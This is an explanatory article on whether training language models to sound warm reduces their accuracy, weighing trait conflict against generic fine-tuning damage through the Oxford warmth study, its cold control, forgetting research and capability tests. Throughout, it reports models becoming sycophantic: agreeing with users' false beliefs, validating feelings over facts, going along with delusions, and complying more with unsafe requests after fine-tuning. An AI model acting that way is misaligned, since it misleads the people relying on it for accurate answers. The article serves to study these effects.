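# Does warmth training make language models less accurate, or does any fine-tuning? How studies separate the two

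## Two explanations for the accuracy lost in warmth training

Language models give more wrong answers after developers retrain them to sound warm. They also agree more often with users who state a false belief, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

Warmth itself may reduce accuracy. According to the trait-conflict hypothesis, training a model to sound kinder may also make it less likely to contradict anyone. Alternatively, the tone may matter little, because further training on almost any narrow dataset can damage a finished model. If this generic fine-tuning damage explains the loss, a model trained on the same conversations in a flat tone would lose accuracy too.

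In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured an average rise of 7.4 percentage points (pp) in the error rates of five models, which they attributed to warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, found comparable losses in models trained on the same kind of conversations without added warmth. They attributed the losses mainly to the data. If they are right, the maker of a friendly chatbot could repair the damage with better data, but no dataset would prevent the losses if warmth itself conflicts with accuracy.

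### How developers make a model warm

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset pairs prompts with example responses, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. This formula applies to the whole response, not just its tone, so training on a dataset meant to teach warmth also teaches the model the facts, length, layout and stock phrases of the example responses.

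Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and many studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds to it a scaled product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (the dimension that B and A share), training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Persona training is fine-tuning meant to change a model's manner but not its knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from role-play because the model still presents itself as an AI assistant, but one that is more formal, blunter or, in warmth fine-tuning, more caring.

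Researchers usually create the training data without human writers. They take existing conversations between people and a chatbot, have a second model rewrite the chatbot's responses in a friendly, empathetic tone without changing the facts, and fine-tune the target model on the result. Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite the responses in 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. An open model such as Llama trained on this data is therefore imitating text that ChatGPT wrote and GPT-4o revised.

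### Why warmth and honesty might conflict

People bend the truth to spare feelings. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) modelled polite speech as a competition among the goals of conveying information, being kind and looking good. They observe that socially aware speakers exaggerate or prevaricate when the truth is uncomfortable. *I Like the Food You Made!*, a paper on overly positive feedback, describes an earlier experiment in which participants assessed a badly written essay. They inflated their assessment more when they learned that the person who would hear it had recently gone through a difficult time.

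None of this involves language models, but Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that something similar happens in them. Models learn from human text, in which warm phrasing occurs alongside accommodation and the avoidance of direct contradiction, so training that makes the phrasing more probable should make the accommodation more probable too. Another possible cause they suggest is a later stage of development, in which human raters compare a model's responses and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who reward warmth over correctness would push the model towards agreement. Warmth fine-tuning uses no raters, so any such tendency would have to be present in the original model already, and the new training would amplify it.

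*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains the idea geometrically. A model's internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, called activations, and on this account a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. If θ is the angle between the direction for warmth and the direction for compliance with unsafe requests, then a shift of length d along the warmth direction also moves the model by d·cos θ along the compliance direction. This is the full distance d if the two directions are the same and zero if they are perpendicular.

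The measurements give this account mixed support. Before any fine-tuning, the cosine was high in Llama-3.1-8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models, and the account predicts little spillover where the cosine is low. The account also applies to sycophancy only by analogy, because complying with a harmful request is different from agreeing with a false belief.

### How ordinary fine-tuning does damage

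The case for generic damage draws on a larger literature, most of which has nothing to do with tone. Its basic observation is forgetting: models that train on a new task tend to get worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then retested it on unrelated benchmarks. These included MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Under SFT, gains on the new task came with substantial losses elsewhere. The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's outputs, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

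KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over possible responses y. The value is zero when the two models behave identically. A curve fitted to this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues built as a cleaner test.

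Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that larger models forget less and that a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) also reduces forgetting. Small models already trained on a lot of text forgot the most, since they had little spare capacity. Their 205-million-parameter model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

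Fine-tuning does not have to reduce accuracy, though. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. A mild run moved TruthfulQA from 30.0% to 29.5% and MMLU from 43.6% to 44.4%, while a deliberately harsh run lowered them to 24.5% and 36.4%. Nie then used the harshly trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which practised on its own partial answers. The copy moved as far from the original as its teacher had, but it kept 95% of the original's scores, while the teacher kept 83%. Distance alone did not predict the loss here, which fits poorly with the KL result, but this was one very small model and Nie's measure of distance compared only surface wording.

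Much of the forgetting seems to come from distribution shift, a mismatch between the fine-tuning text and something else, often the test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's output, mostly ShareGPT conversations, and found that the models picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Some scores fell below those of the original models, which the team attributed to tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They started with base models rather than finished assistants, so the result applies only loosely to assistants. Shi and colleagues make the same argument about recent assistants, pointing out that ShareGPT contains multi-turn conversations, while the usual tests consist of single questions about facts and reasoning.

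The training text can also differ from what the model would have written. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on short programming problems and measured the average relative change in its scores on other tasks. The scores fell by 34.7% after training on the dataset's reference answers and by 5.3% after training on the same answers rephrased by Llama. They rose by 3.1% after training on Llama's own correct answers.

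The three sets had average perplexities of 4.83, 1.69 and 1.16. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and its minimum is 1. Wu and colleagues then excluded the most improbable words in the reference answers from training, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text. The loss on other tasks fell to 0.2%. This result is more persuasive than the comparison of the three sets, because the answers came from the same source as before.

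Later work complicates the proposed fix more than the explanation for the lost accuracy. *Retaining by Doing*, an October 2025 paper on forgetting, reports that training on text generated once by the original model is not enough to prevent forgetting, but regenerating the text at every pass through the data can reduce it substantially.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own current outputs and forgets less. A better teacher does not close the gap either. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small Qwen model learned almost nothing from the strongest teacher available and did best with a teacher of its own size. That study did not use SFT, but it also found that a model can learn poorly from text or guidance far from what it would normally write.

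Fine-tuning on new facts harms accuracy in a more specific way. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) identified facts that Google's PaLM 2-S never got right when questioned repeatedly, and varied their share of the training set. The model learned these facts slowly, and its errors on other questions rose in proportion to the number it learned. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the training set instead of 50 avoided most of the harm.

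*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer models. When half the training facts were unknown to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points. When all the training facts were familiar, its accuracy held steady. On ordinary instruction data, the model finished 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting point, and LoRA again did little to prevent the loss. This cause looks minor for warmth training, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models after two passes through the training data, about when the decline in Kaplan's experiment was only beginning.

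Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), who trace this finding to Qi and colleagues (2024), fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on two general instruction datasets. In every case, the models fulfilled more unsafe requests afterwards. The increase was far smaller when the Llama model was trained on its own answers to the same questions, which fits Wu's result.

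*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on school mathematics alone weakened refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that triggers a refusal, which would explain why refusals can be restored. Refusals affect measured accuracy in the Oxford study because its disinformation test counts a refusal as a correct answer.

### Splitting the loss in two

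To separate the two explanations, researchers need a third model that goes through the same training without the warmth. Write E for the error rate. Then:

- total change = E(warm) − E(original)
- generic damage = E(neutral) − E(original)
- net warmth effect = E(warm) − E(neutral)

In a hypothetical study, the original model errs on 20% of questions, the neutral model on 24% and the warm model on 27%. The total change is 7 percentage points (pp), of which 4 pp is generic damage and 3 pp is the net warmth effect. Without the neutral model, all 7 pp would look like an effect of warmth. The neutral model can also be more accurate than the original. If it erred on only 18% of questions, the net warmth effect would be 9 pp, which is more than the total change.

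Studies use different neutral models for comparison. A cold control is a model trained on responses rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. A no-tone control is trained on the original responses. A style-matched baseline is trained on responses that went through the same rewriter as the warm ones and match them in length and format.

The sum always balances, because E(neutral) cancels out. Reading the 3 pp as the effect of warmth takes an assumption, namely that both trained models suffered the same generic damage. Let G(warm) and G(neutral) stand for the generic damage in each run and W for the true effect of warmth. What the subtraction yields is:

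E(warm) − E(neutral) = W + [G(warm) − G(neutral)]

If the warm run did 6 pp of generic damage and the neutral run 4 pp, then W is 1 pp and not 3.

Warm text, with its endearments and expressions of sympathy, may differ more from what the original model would write than the unedited ShareGPT responses do. If so, the results of Shenfeld and colleagues and Wu and colleagues suggest that training on the same number of warm examples will change the model more and reduce its accuracy more. Warm text could also be closer to what the model would write, since another model wrote the unedited responses and rewriting them might make them more predictable.

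To help separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general, researchers can measure the perplexity of the warm and neutral datasets under the original model, and compare warm and neutral models that have moved equally far from it. The comparison can't fully separate the two effects. A model has to change its outputs to become warm, so part of the distance comes from the warmth.

Chance also affects results. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Error rates on factual questions may be steadier, but a 3-percentage-point gap between two single runs would be weak evidence.

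### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations can hold at once, each with a share of the loss. In their pure forms they predict different results.

| Test | Trait conflict | Generic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral controls | Error rates stay near the original model's | Error rates rise about as much as the warm model's |
| General capability tests | Scores hold | Scores fall |
| Factual questions without social pressure | Small net warmth effect | Warm and neutral models lose about equally |
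| Questions with social pressure | Large net warmth effect | Warm and neutral models still lose about equally |

Social pressure here means that the user states a wrong belief, or confides some sadness that makes a correction unwelcome.

Capability tests are the least decisive of these. They measure capability retention, or how well general knowledge and reasoning survive fine-tuning. Exam questions involve no user to please, so a trait conflict should not affect the scores. But generic damage from fine-tuning can also be selective. Training on unknown facts impairs recall of other facts, and training on mathematics can weaken refusals while mathematical performance stays competitive. Steady exam scores are therefore evidence against broad damage, but they don't rule out narrower damage.

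The comparison under social pressure is more informative, provided that it includes a neutral control. Suppose the net warmth effect is 3 pp on plain questions and 10 pp on questions in which the user states a wrong belief. Damage shared by the warm and neutral models would not easily explain the extra 7 pp. Comparing the warm model only with the original would not support that inference, because a damaged model may favor the right answer by a smaller margin, and a user's wrong suggestion could then change its answer regardless of the model's tone.

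## The Oxford experiment and its cold-trained control

Ibrahim and colleagues released their study in July 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. As a control, they also trained three of their five models on text rewritten to sound cold, not on neutral text. The evidence that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, lowers accuracy comes largely from those three models.

### How the team made the warm models

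The team started with about 100,000 ShareGPT chats. They filtered out "not safe for work" material and sorted the rest by type (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other). They then sampled equally from each type so that the models would not become warm at only one kind of task or unlearn refusing. The final set had 1,617 conversations of at most 20 turns, containing 3,667 ChatGPT responses.

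The team sorted the chats with crude text patterns. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", but ChatGPT also used those phrases when a user caught it in a mistake. The chats labelled as refusals made up a sixth of the sample, and some of them may show the chatbot backing down instead. In one of the team's examples, the warm Mistral model gets a trivia question wrong after apologising for an earlier mix-up, although the test consisted of a single message. A model could pick up the habit of apologising for earlier mistakes from multi-turn chats, whatever their tone.

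For the warm rewrites, the team told GPT-4o to add empathy, reassurance, informal phrasing and words such as "we". They also told it to validate the user's feelings, so "warmth" in this study includes something close to agreement.

The team checked the rewrites by comparing 50 of them with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to 6% of all the rewrites could be faulty (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound), or a little over 200 responses. A model trained on those would learn some errors along with the tone.

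The five models were Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all already trained as assistants. The team trained the first four with LoRA at rank 8 and a scaling constant α of 16. LoRA normally multiplies what it adds to the weights by α divided by the rank, so here the addition was doubled. The learning rate was 0.00001, and each update averaged over 16 examples of up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If each conversation made one example, two passes through the data would take about 200 updates, which is fairly light training.

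GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service adjusts all the weights, and customers can set the learning rate only as a multiple of an undisclosed base value.

Training ran for ten epochs, or passes through the data, and the team had to choose which saved copy to test. They generated responses to 1,500 prompts kept out of the training set and scored them with SocioT Warmth, an automatic metric built on GPT-2, a small older language model. In simplified form:

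warmth(text) = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The full version also uses lover, mentor and idol on the warm side, and enemy, examiner and dictator on the cold side. Warmth scores rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the team tested the copies from the second epoch. Choosing by warmth counts in the study's favour, because choosing the copies with the worst accuracy would have exaggerated the effect.

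The metric itself is questionable, however. Shi and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses that people had rated for empathy, and it gave the higher score to the response the raters preferred in only 31% of the pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals, so the models probably were warmer. But the metric's weakness casts doubt on the choice to stop at epoch 2, and on any other setting that the team tuned by this score.

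### How much accuracy the warm models lost

The team tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions), and on all 125 questions from Disinfo (conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods). They reworded the MedQA cases as a user might put them, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother". The models wrote free-text answers of up to 300 tokens, which GPT-4o graded.

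The original models' error rates ran from 4% to 35% depending on the task. After warmth fine-tuning, error rates on plain questions, with no emotion or false belief added, rose by:

- 8.6 pp on MedQA
- 8.4 pp on TruthfulQA
- 5.4 pp on Disinfo
- 4.9 pp on TriviaQA

The simple mean of these is 6.8 pp. The headline average of 7.43 pp comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of warmth training while allowing for differences between tasks and between models:

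log [P(wrong) / (1 − P(wrong))] = β₀ + β₁·warm + task term + model term

Here "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for the original model. The average is higher than the simple mean partly because Disinfo has a quarter as many questions as the other tests and so carries less weight.

The estimate of β₁ was 0.4266, so warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. The increase in percentage points depends on the starting error rate. An error rate of 5% becomes 7.5%, one of 20% becomes 27.7%, and one of 35% becomes 45.2%. The 7.43 pp figure is an average across different starting error rates.

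Ibrahim and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this effect. That value reflects the large number of answers, but each model was trained to be warm only once, so it does not account for how much a second run with a different random seed would have differed.

The losses also varied a great deal between models. These are the error rates on plain questions that the team released in July 2025, averaged over the four tests:

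| Model | Original | Warm | Rise (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 29.3% | 29.5% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 12.2% | 4.1 |
| Llama-70b | 21.5% | 26.3% | 4.8 |
| Qwen-32b | 17.3% | 27.0% | 9.7 |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 32.1% | 15.1 |

(Small mismatches are due to rounding.) Nearly half of the total rise comes from Mistral-Small alone, and Llama-8b barely changed.

The study's abstract gives the increase as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The overall average and all four task averages are below 10 pp. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small of the five models falls within the range. The upper end appears to come from the hardest conditions. Qwen-32b's error rate, for example, rose by 27.5 pp when the user both expressed sadness and stated a false belief. The range is best read as describing the worse combinations of model and condition, and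 7 pp is a better summary of the increase on ordinary factual questions.

The publicity made this more confusing. In their press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) restated the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and also wrote that warm chatbots were up to 30% less accurate. The University of Oxford (2026) used only percentage points in a news page with the same title.

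Qwen-32b's error rate rose from 17.3% to 27.0%, an increase of 9.7 percentage points, or 56% more mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 73.0%, a relative drop of 12%. Across the tasks, errors rose by an average of 60.3% in relative terms, so "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" understates the result.

### The cold control

To test whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten to sound colder. The instructions were to remove reassurance, encouragement, exclamation marks and every "we", but keep the facts, code and bulleted lists. By July 2025 the team had trained Qwen-32b and Llama-70b on the cold conversations, and they added GPT-4o before publication.

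The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to their original error rates, while Llama-70b improved. The cold models also consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the experimental conditions after correction for multiple tests. Those conditions include messages with emotions and false beliefs as well as plain questions.

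The cold models' results are evidence against several simple explanations. If the ShareGPT conversations were harmful, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, because they trained on the same user messages and underlying answers. GPT-4o's rewriting or too high a learning rate should also have harmed both the warm and cold models. For Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, the warm and cold runs used all the same settings.

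The control is also evidence against one form of the distribution-shift argument. Like the warm models, the cold models were trained on multi-turn chats and tested on single factual questions, and this mismatch did not lower their accuracy overall. The drop in accuracy in the warm versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b therefore had something to do with how the warm responses were worded.

The GPT-4o result is some further evidence that warmth training itself reduces accuracy. The team fine-tuned the same version of GPT-4o that had written the warm responses, so its training text was partly its own. Wu and colleagues found that training on a model's own wording does much less harm to its other abilities, yet the warm GPT-4o still made 4.1 percentage points more errors on plain questions. This evidence is weak because GPT-4o wrote that text only under instructions to be warm, and much of the content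 came from older ChatGPT responses.

### A cold model is not a neutral one

What the control can't do is measure the net warmth effect, which requires a neutral model. Cold training may have effects of its own. Write C for the effect of the cold style on the error rate, with W (warmth) and G (generic damage) as before. Then:

- E(cold) − E(original) = G(cold) + C
- E(warm) − E(cold) = W − C + [G(warm) − G(cold)]

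A cold model that is as accurate as the original may therefore be undamaged, or its cold style may have offset the damage from training.

Suppose that training on these chats adds 4 pp of errors whatever the tone, and that a terse style removes 3 pp. The cold model would end up 1 pp worse than the original, which is about where the cold Qwen-32b was on plain questions. Someone who treated the cold model as neutral would attribute 1 pp of the warm Qwen-32b's 9.7 pp loss to fine-tuning in general and 8.7 pp to warmth, when the correct figure for warmth in this example is 5.7 pp.

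The Llama-70b results suggest that cold training is not a neutral control. The cold version erred on 14.6% of plain questions, about 7 percentage points less than the original model, so cold training removed about a third of the errors. The warm version's error rate was 11.7 points higher than the cold version's but only 4.8 points higher than the original's, so more than half of the gap between warm and cold came from the cold model's improvement.

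It is unclear why Llama-70b improved after cold training. A concise model may state its answer sooner and more plainly, which helps when responses are cut off at 300 tokens and graded by another model. In that case, the improvement has little to do with warmth. But cold training might also make a model less accommodating, so that accuracy falls steadily from cold to neutral to warm. Llama-70b's result would then support the trait-conflict hypothesis, although the warm–cold gap would still overstate the effect of warmth alone.

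Some evidence for the second reading comes from a different kind of test. The LessWrong post *emergent sycophancy* tested trained models in ten-step conversations with a simulated user who becomes increasingly erratic. A judge scored how well the models pushed back and how far they went along with the user's delusions. Warm training made the results worse and cold training made them better. The test measured how models handle delusions, not their factual accuracy, but it is another case in which cold training moved a model away from its starting point. In the Oxford study, neither Qwen-32b nor GPT-4o showed a clear gain from cold training, so the benefit is not general.

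Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that the two styles "may differ along dimensions beyond warmth alone", and conclude that warmth-related changes "probably" drive the losses. The cold control supports this cautious conclusion, but not the stronger claims that appear elsewhere. Their introduction presents the follow-up experiments as showing that warmth training itself accounts for the lower accuracy, and the University of Oxford page lists "Warmth itself is the cause" as a key finding.

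The warm and cold training sets also differed in ways other than warmth. The cold instructions asked for concise responses, while the warm ones only asked GPT-4o not to add much. The cold responses may also have gone through GPT-4o twice, since the team seem to have made the cold set by removing the warmth from the warm one, judging by their 2025 description. A second rewrite could make text more uniform and easier for a model to predict, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that training on such text does less damage. Length alone explains little, since most of the warm models' accuracy losses remained after a statistical adjustment for it.

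A less obvious difference between the warm and cold training data is in the apologies. If some of the chats show ChatGPT giving way to a user, a warm rewrite would keep the apology and probably embellish it. A cold rewrite would tend to reduce it to a bare correction, because the instructions say to cut expressions of care and reassurance. The warm model would then be trained on more examples of backing down than the cold one. A model trained on the unedited responses, which still contain the apologies, could pick up the same habit without any added warmth. Nobody has tested this, but a cold control could in this way miss damage that comes from the conversations themselves.

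GPT-4o's control has a separate weakness, which is that it was trained at a lower learning rate than the warm model. The team set the learning-rate multiplier to 0.25 for the warm model and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training at higher rates was prone to "abrupt drops and instability". They were trying to match the pace at which the open models' warmth scores had changed. That is reasonable for producing a comparable change in style, but it makes for a poor test of whether fine-tuning does damage, because lower learning rates cause less forgetting, as Marek and colleagues found. The instability also suggests that the cold dataset could disrupt GPT-4o without any warmth in it. Training on both datasets at both rates would have allowed a fairer comparison.

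That leaves Qwen-32b and Llama-70b as the two clean comparisons, with one cold run each. In Qwen-32b, the cold model stayed near the original and the warm one got much worse, as the trait-conflict hypothesis predicts. Llama-70b also got worse with warmth training, but by less, and its cold version can't serve as a neutral baseline.

The two smallest models, Llama-8b and Mistral-Small, had no cold control, although small models are the most likely to be damaged by fine-tuning of any kind. Mistral-Small had the largest loss on plain questions of all five models, 15.1 pp, and without a control, we can't tell how much of that loss any fine-tuning would have caused. Llama-8b hardly changed on plain questions, but it was the only one of the five to lose clearly on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models are more easily damaged. Shi and colleagues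 found damage without added warmth in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of Llama-8b, so their finding doesn't contradict the cold results for the much larger Qwen-32b and Llama-70b.

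## General capability tests after warmth training

One of the Oxford study's four follow-up checks, alongside the cold control, tested whether the models kept their general capabilities after warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original and warm models standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal, and most scores barely changed. If fine-tuning had damaged the models generally, these scores should have fallen along with factual accuracy. The researchers conclude that warmth training had a more selective effect, changing how the models trade accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation.

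This reasoning works only if the scores really did not fall and the tests are sensitive to whatever makes a model worse at factual questions.

### The Oxford scores

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering subjects from school mathematics to professional law. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, with 1,319 in the usual test set. The model writes out its working and gives a number as its final answer. AdvBench is a list of harmful requests, scored by the percentage that a model refuses.

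Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the first version of the study, published the exact scores (original → warm):

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 63.8% → 55.2% | 77.1% → 75.2% | 97.9% → 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% → 82.2% | 85.9% → 86.7% | 98.7% → 98.5% |
| Llama-70b | 83.4% → 83.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% | 95.4% → 93.5% |
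| Qwen-32b | 81.7% → 82.9% | 86.3% → 86.4% | 99.0% → 98.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5% → 70.5% | 84.9% → 82.2% | 51.5% → 52.1% |

The *Nature* paper mentions one exception to the steady scores, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 pp on MMLU. GPT-4o is arguably another, since it lost 2.1 pp and its 95% confidence intervals before and after training (83.7–85.0% and 81.6–82.9%) don't overlap. Its MMLU loss is about half the 4.1 pp it lost on plain factual questions. The difference is larger in relative terms, since its factual errors rose by about half and its MMLU errors by only 13%.

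Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in the experiments of Fraser and colleagues, so the steady AdvBench scores suggest that the Oxford training was light. But four of the five models refused more than 95% of the requests before the training, and a strong tendency to refuse can weaken somewhat without changing the score.

Ranking the models by how much they lost on MMLU gives nearly the reverse of their ranking by losses on plain factual questions. Mistral-Small lost 15.1 pp on plain questions and nothing on MMLU, while Llama-8b lost 8.6 pp on MMLU and only 0.2 pp on plain questions. If one general kind of damage caused both losses, the rankings should be similar. The mismatch suggests that there is no single general cause, though the evidence is limited because it comes from only five models.

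If Llama-8b could lose 8.6 percentage points on MMLU with almost no loss on factual questions, MMLU is a poor guide to factual accuracy. A steady MMLU score in another model is therefore only weak evidence against generic fine-tuning damage to its factual recall.

The table also lacks a neutral or cold model, so Llama-8b's fall could be due to warmth or to any training on these conversations.

### Smaller models in a second study

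In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang measured MMLU in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. All four lost accuracy:

- Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.93% to 60.06% (3.87 pp)
- Mistral-7B fell from 59.83% to 57.40% (2.43 pp)
- SmolLM3-3B fell from 59.18% to 57.11% (2.07 pp)
- Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71.69% to 70.20% (1.49 pp)

These figures are for the paper's own method, which pairs warm, calming responses with user messages rewritten to sound disagreeable. The paper gives no MMLU scores for the plain warmth training it used as a baseline, or for a model trained on neutral responses.

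Cheung and Yang call the declines modest and consistent with the Oxford results, but generic damage from fine-tuning would also produce them. The models were small, and the learning rate was 0.0002, 20 times the Oxford setting for open models. Marek and colleagues found that small models and high learning rates both increase forgetting.

### Exam questions and open questions

A model can score lower on MMLU without knowing less. Cheung and Yang avoided multiple-choice tests in their safety measurements because warmth training makes models worse at following the answer format. The Oxford team used text patterns to extract MMLU answers, and this method can miss a correct answer if the model discusses it instead of giving its letter.

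The Oxford tests also used zero-shot prompts, which include no example questions. Cheung and Yang used five examples, and their Llama model lost less than half as much as Oxford's Llama-8b despite a higher learning rate. Examples teach the format, so part of the 8.6 pp drop may have been a formatting problem, but the evidence is weak because the training data also differed.

Prompt format can greatly affect how much a model seems to have forgotten. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared general Qwen models with versions trained further on computer code. The coding models seemed to have forgotten a lot when given a chat-style prompt without examples, largely because they embedded their answers in code. The same models showed much less forgetting when the prompt began with worked examples.

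In the Oxford study, the tests on which scores held differed in several ways from the four factual tests on which they fell:

| | MMLU | GSM8K | Factual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A letter | Working, then a number | Free text, up to 300 tokens |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Grading | Text patterns | Text patterns | GPT-4o |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a next word other than the most probable one. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most probable word even more likely.

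The same damage from training can lower a model's score much more on a test run at a higher sampling temperature. For example, a model might give the right answer to a question a probability of 90% and a single wrong answer 10% before training, then 75% and 25% afterwards. At a temperature of 0.8, its chance of answering correctly falls from 94% to 80%. At 0.2, it falls from almost 100% to 99.6%.

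Low temperature doesn't always hide damage. If a model was nearly undecided, a small shift can make the wrong answer the most likely one, and at a low temperature the model will then almost always choose it. Temperature can change how much of a loss appears in the score, but it couldn't have created the Oxford losses by itself, since the original and warm models ran at the same temperature on each test.

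The 300-token limit probably matters less. Warm responses were shorter on average (734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models), so the limit is unlikely to have cut them off more often.

Multiple-choice questions are also easier because they show the right answer. A model that can no longer produce a name unprompted may still recognize it among four options, and when it doesn't, it will sometimes guess correctly. If the model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy equals 25% plus three quarters of the share of answers it knows, so losing 4 pp of knowledge lowers the score by only 3 pp.

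GSM8K results address part of this objection. Models answer in free text, and their scores mostly held after warmth training, so writing out an answer is not enough to cause the loss in accuracy. However, GSM8K problems supply the facts needed and test reasoning from them, so the results offer little evidence about recalling facts, which is the main task in TriviaQA.

If the contrast came from a trait conflict, plain trivia questions should have been spared too, because, like exam questions, they involve no user to please. Yet the warm models made 4.9 percentage points more errors on TriviaQA. The difference in format explains the contrast at least as well as warmth does, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which features of a task trigger the losses.

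The missing test would put the same questions to the same models in both formats. MedQA would suit it well, because the original exam questions come with answer options. Researchers could ask each one with and without the options, at the same temperature, and compute:

[E(warm, open) − E(neutral, open)] − [E(warm, choice) − E(neutral, choice)]

A result near zero would mean format makes no difference to the net warmth effect, and the stable MMLU scores would need another explanation, such as the test's subject matter. A large positive result would mean the warm models can still recognise the answers but have become worse at producing them.

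If the neutral model also lost accuracy on open questions but kept its exam scores, the damage would come from fine-tuning in general and affect only some kinds of test. Shi and colleagues found losses on multiple-choice versions of MedQA and TruthfulQA, with and without the warm tone, but they didn't ask the same questions in open form.

### What an average can hide

Even on a single test, the score can stay the same while individual results change. If 10 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 10 others go from wrong to right, a fifth of the results have changed with no effect on the score.

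Harmon and colleagues compare models question by question. They argue that pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable, so learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. F is the share of questions that go from right to wrong (forgetting), and B is the share that go from wrong to right (which they call backward transfer). The change in accuracy is B − F, so comparing average test scores gives only this difference, not F or B separately.

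Some of these changes are due to guessing. On a test with k options, a model that guesses at random is wrong (k − 1)/k of the time. If its overall accuracy is a, its share of lucky guesses must be (1 − a)/(k − 1). Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that chance alone would produce as:

F(chance) = [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

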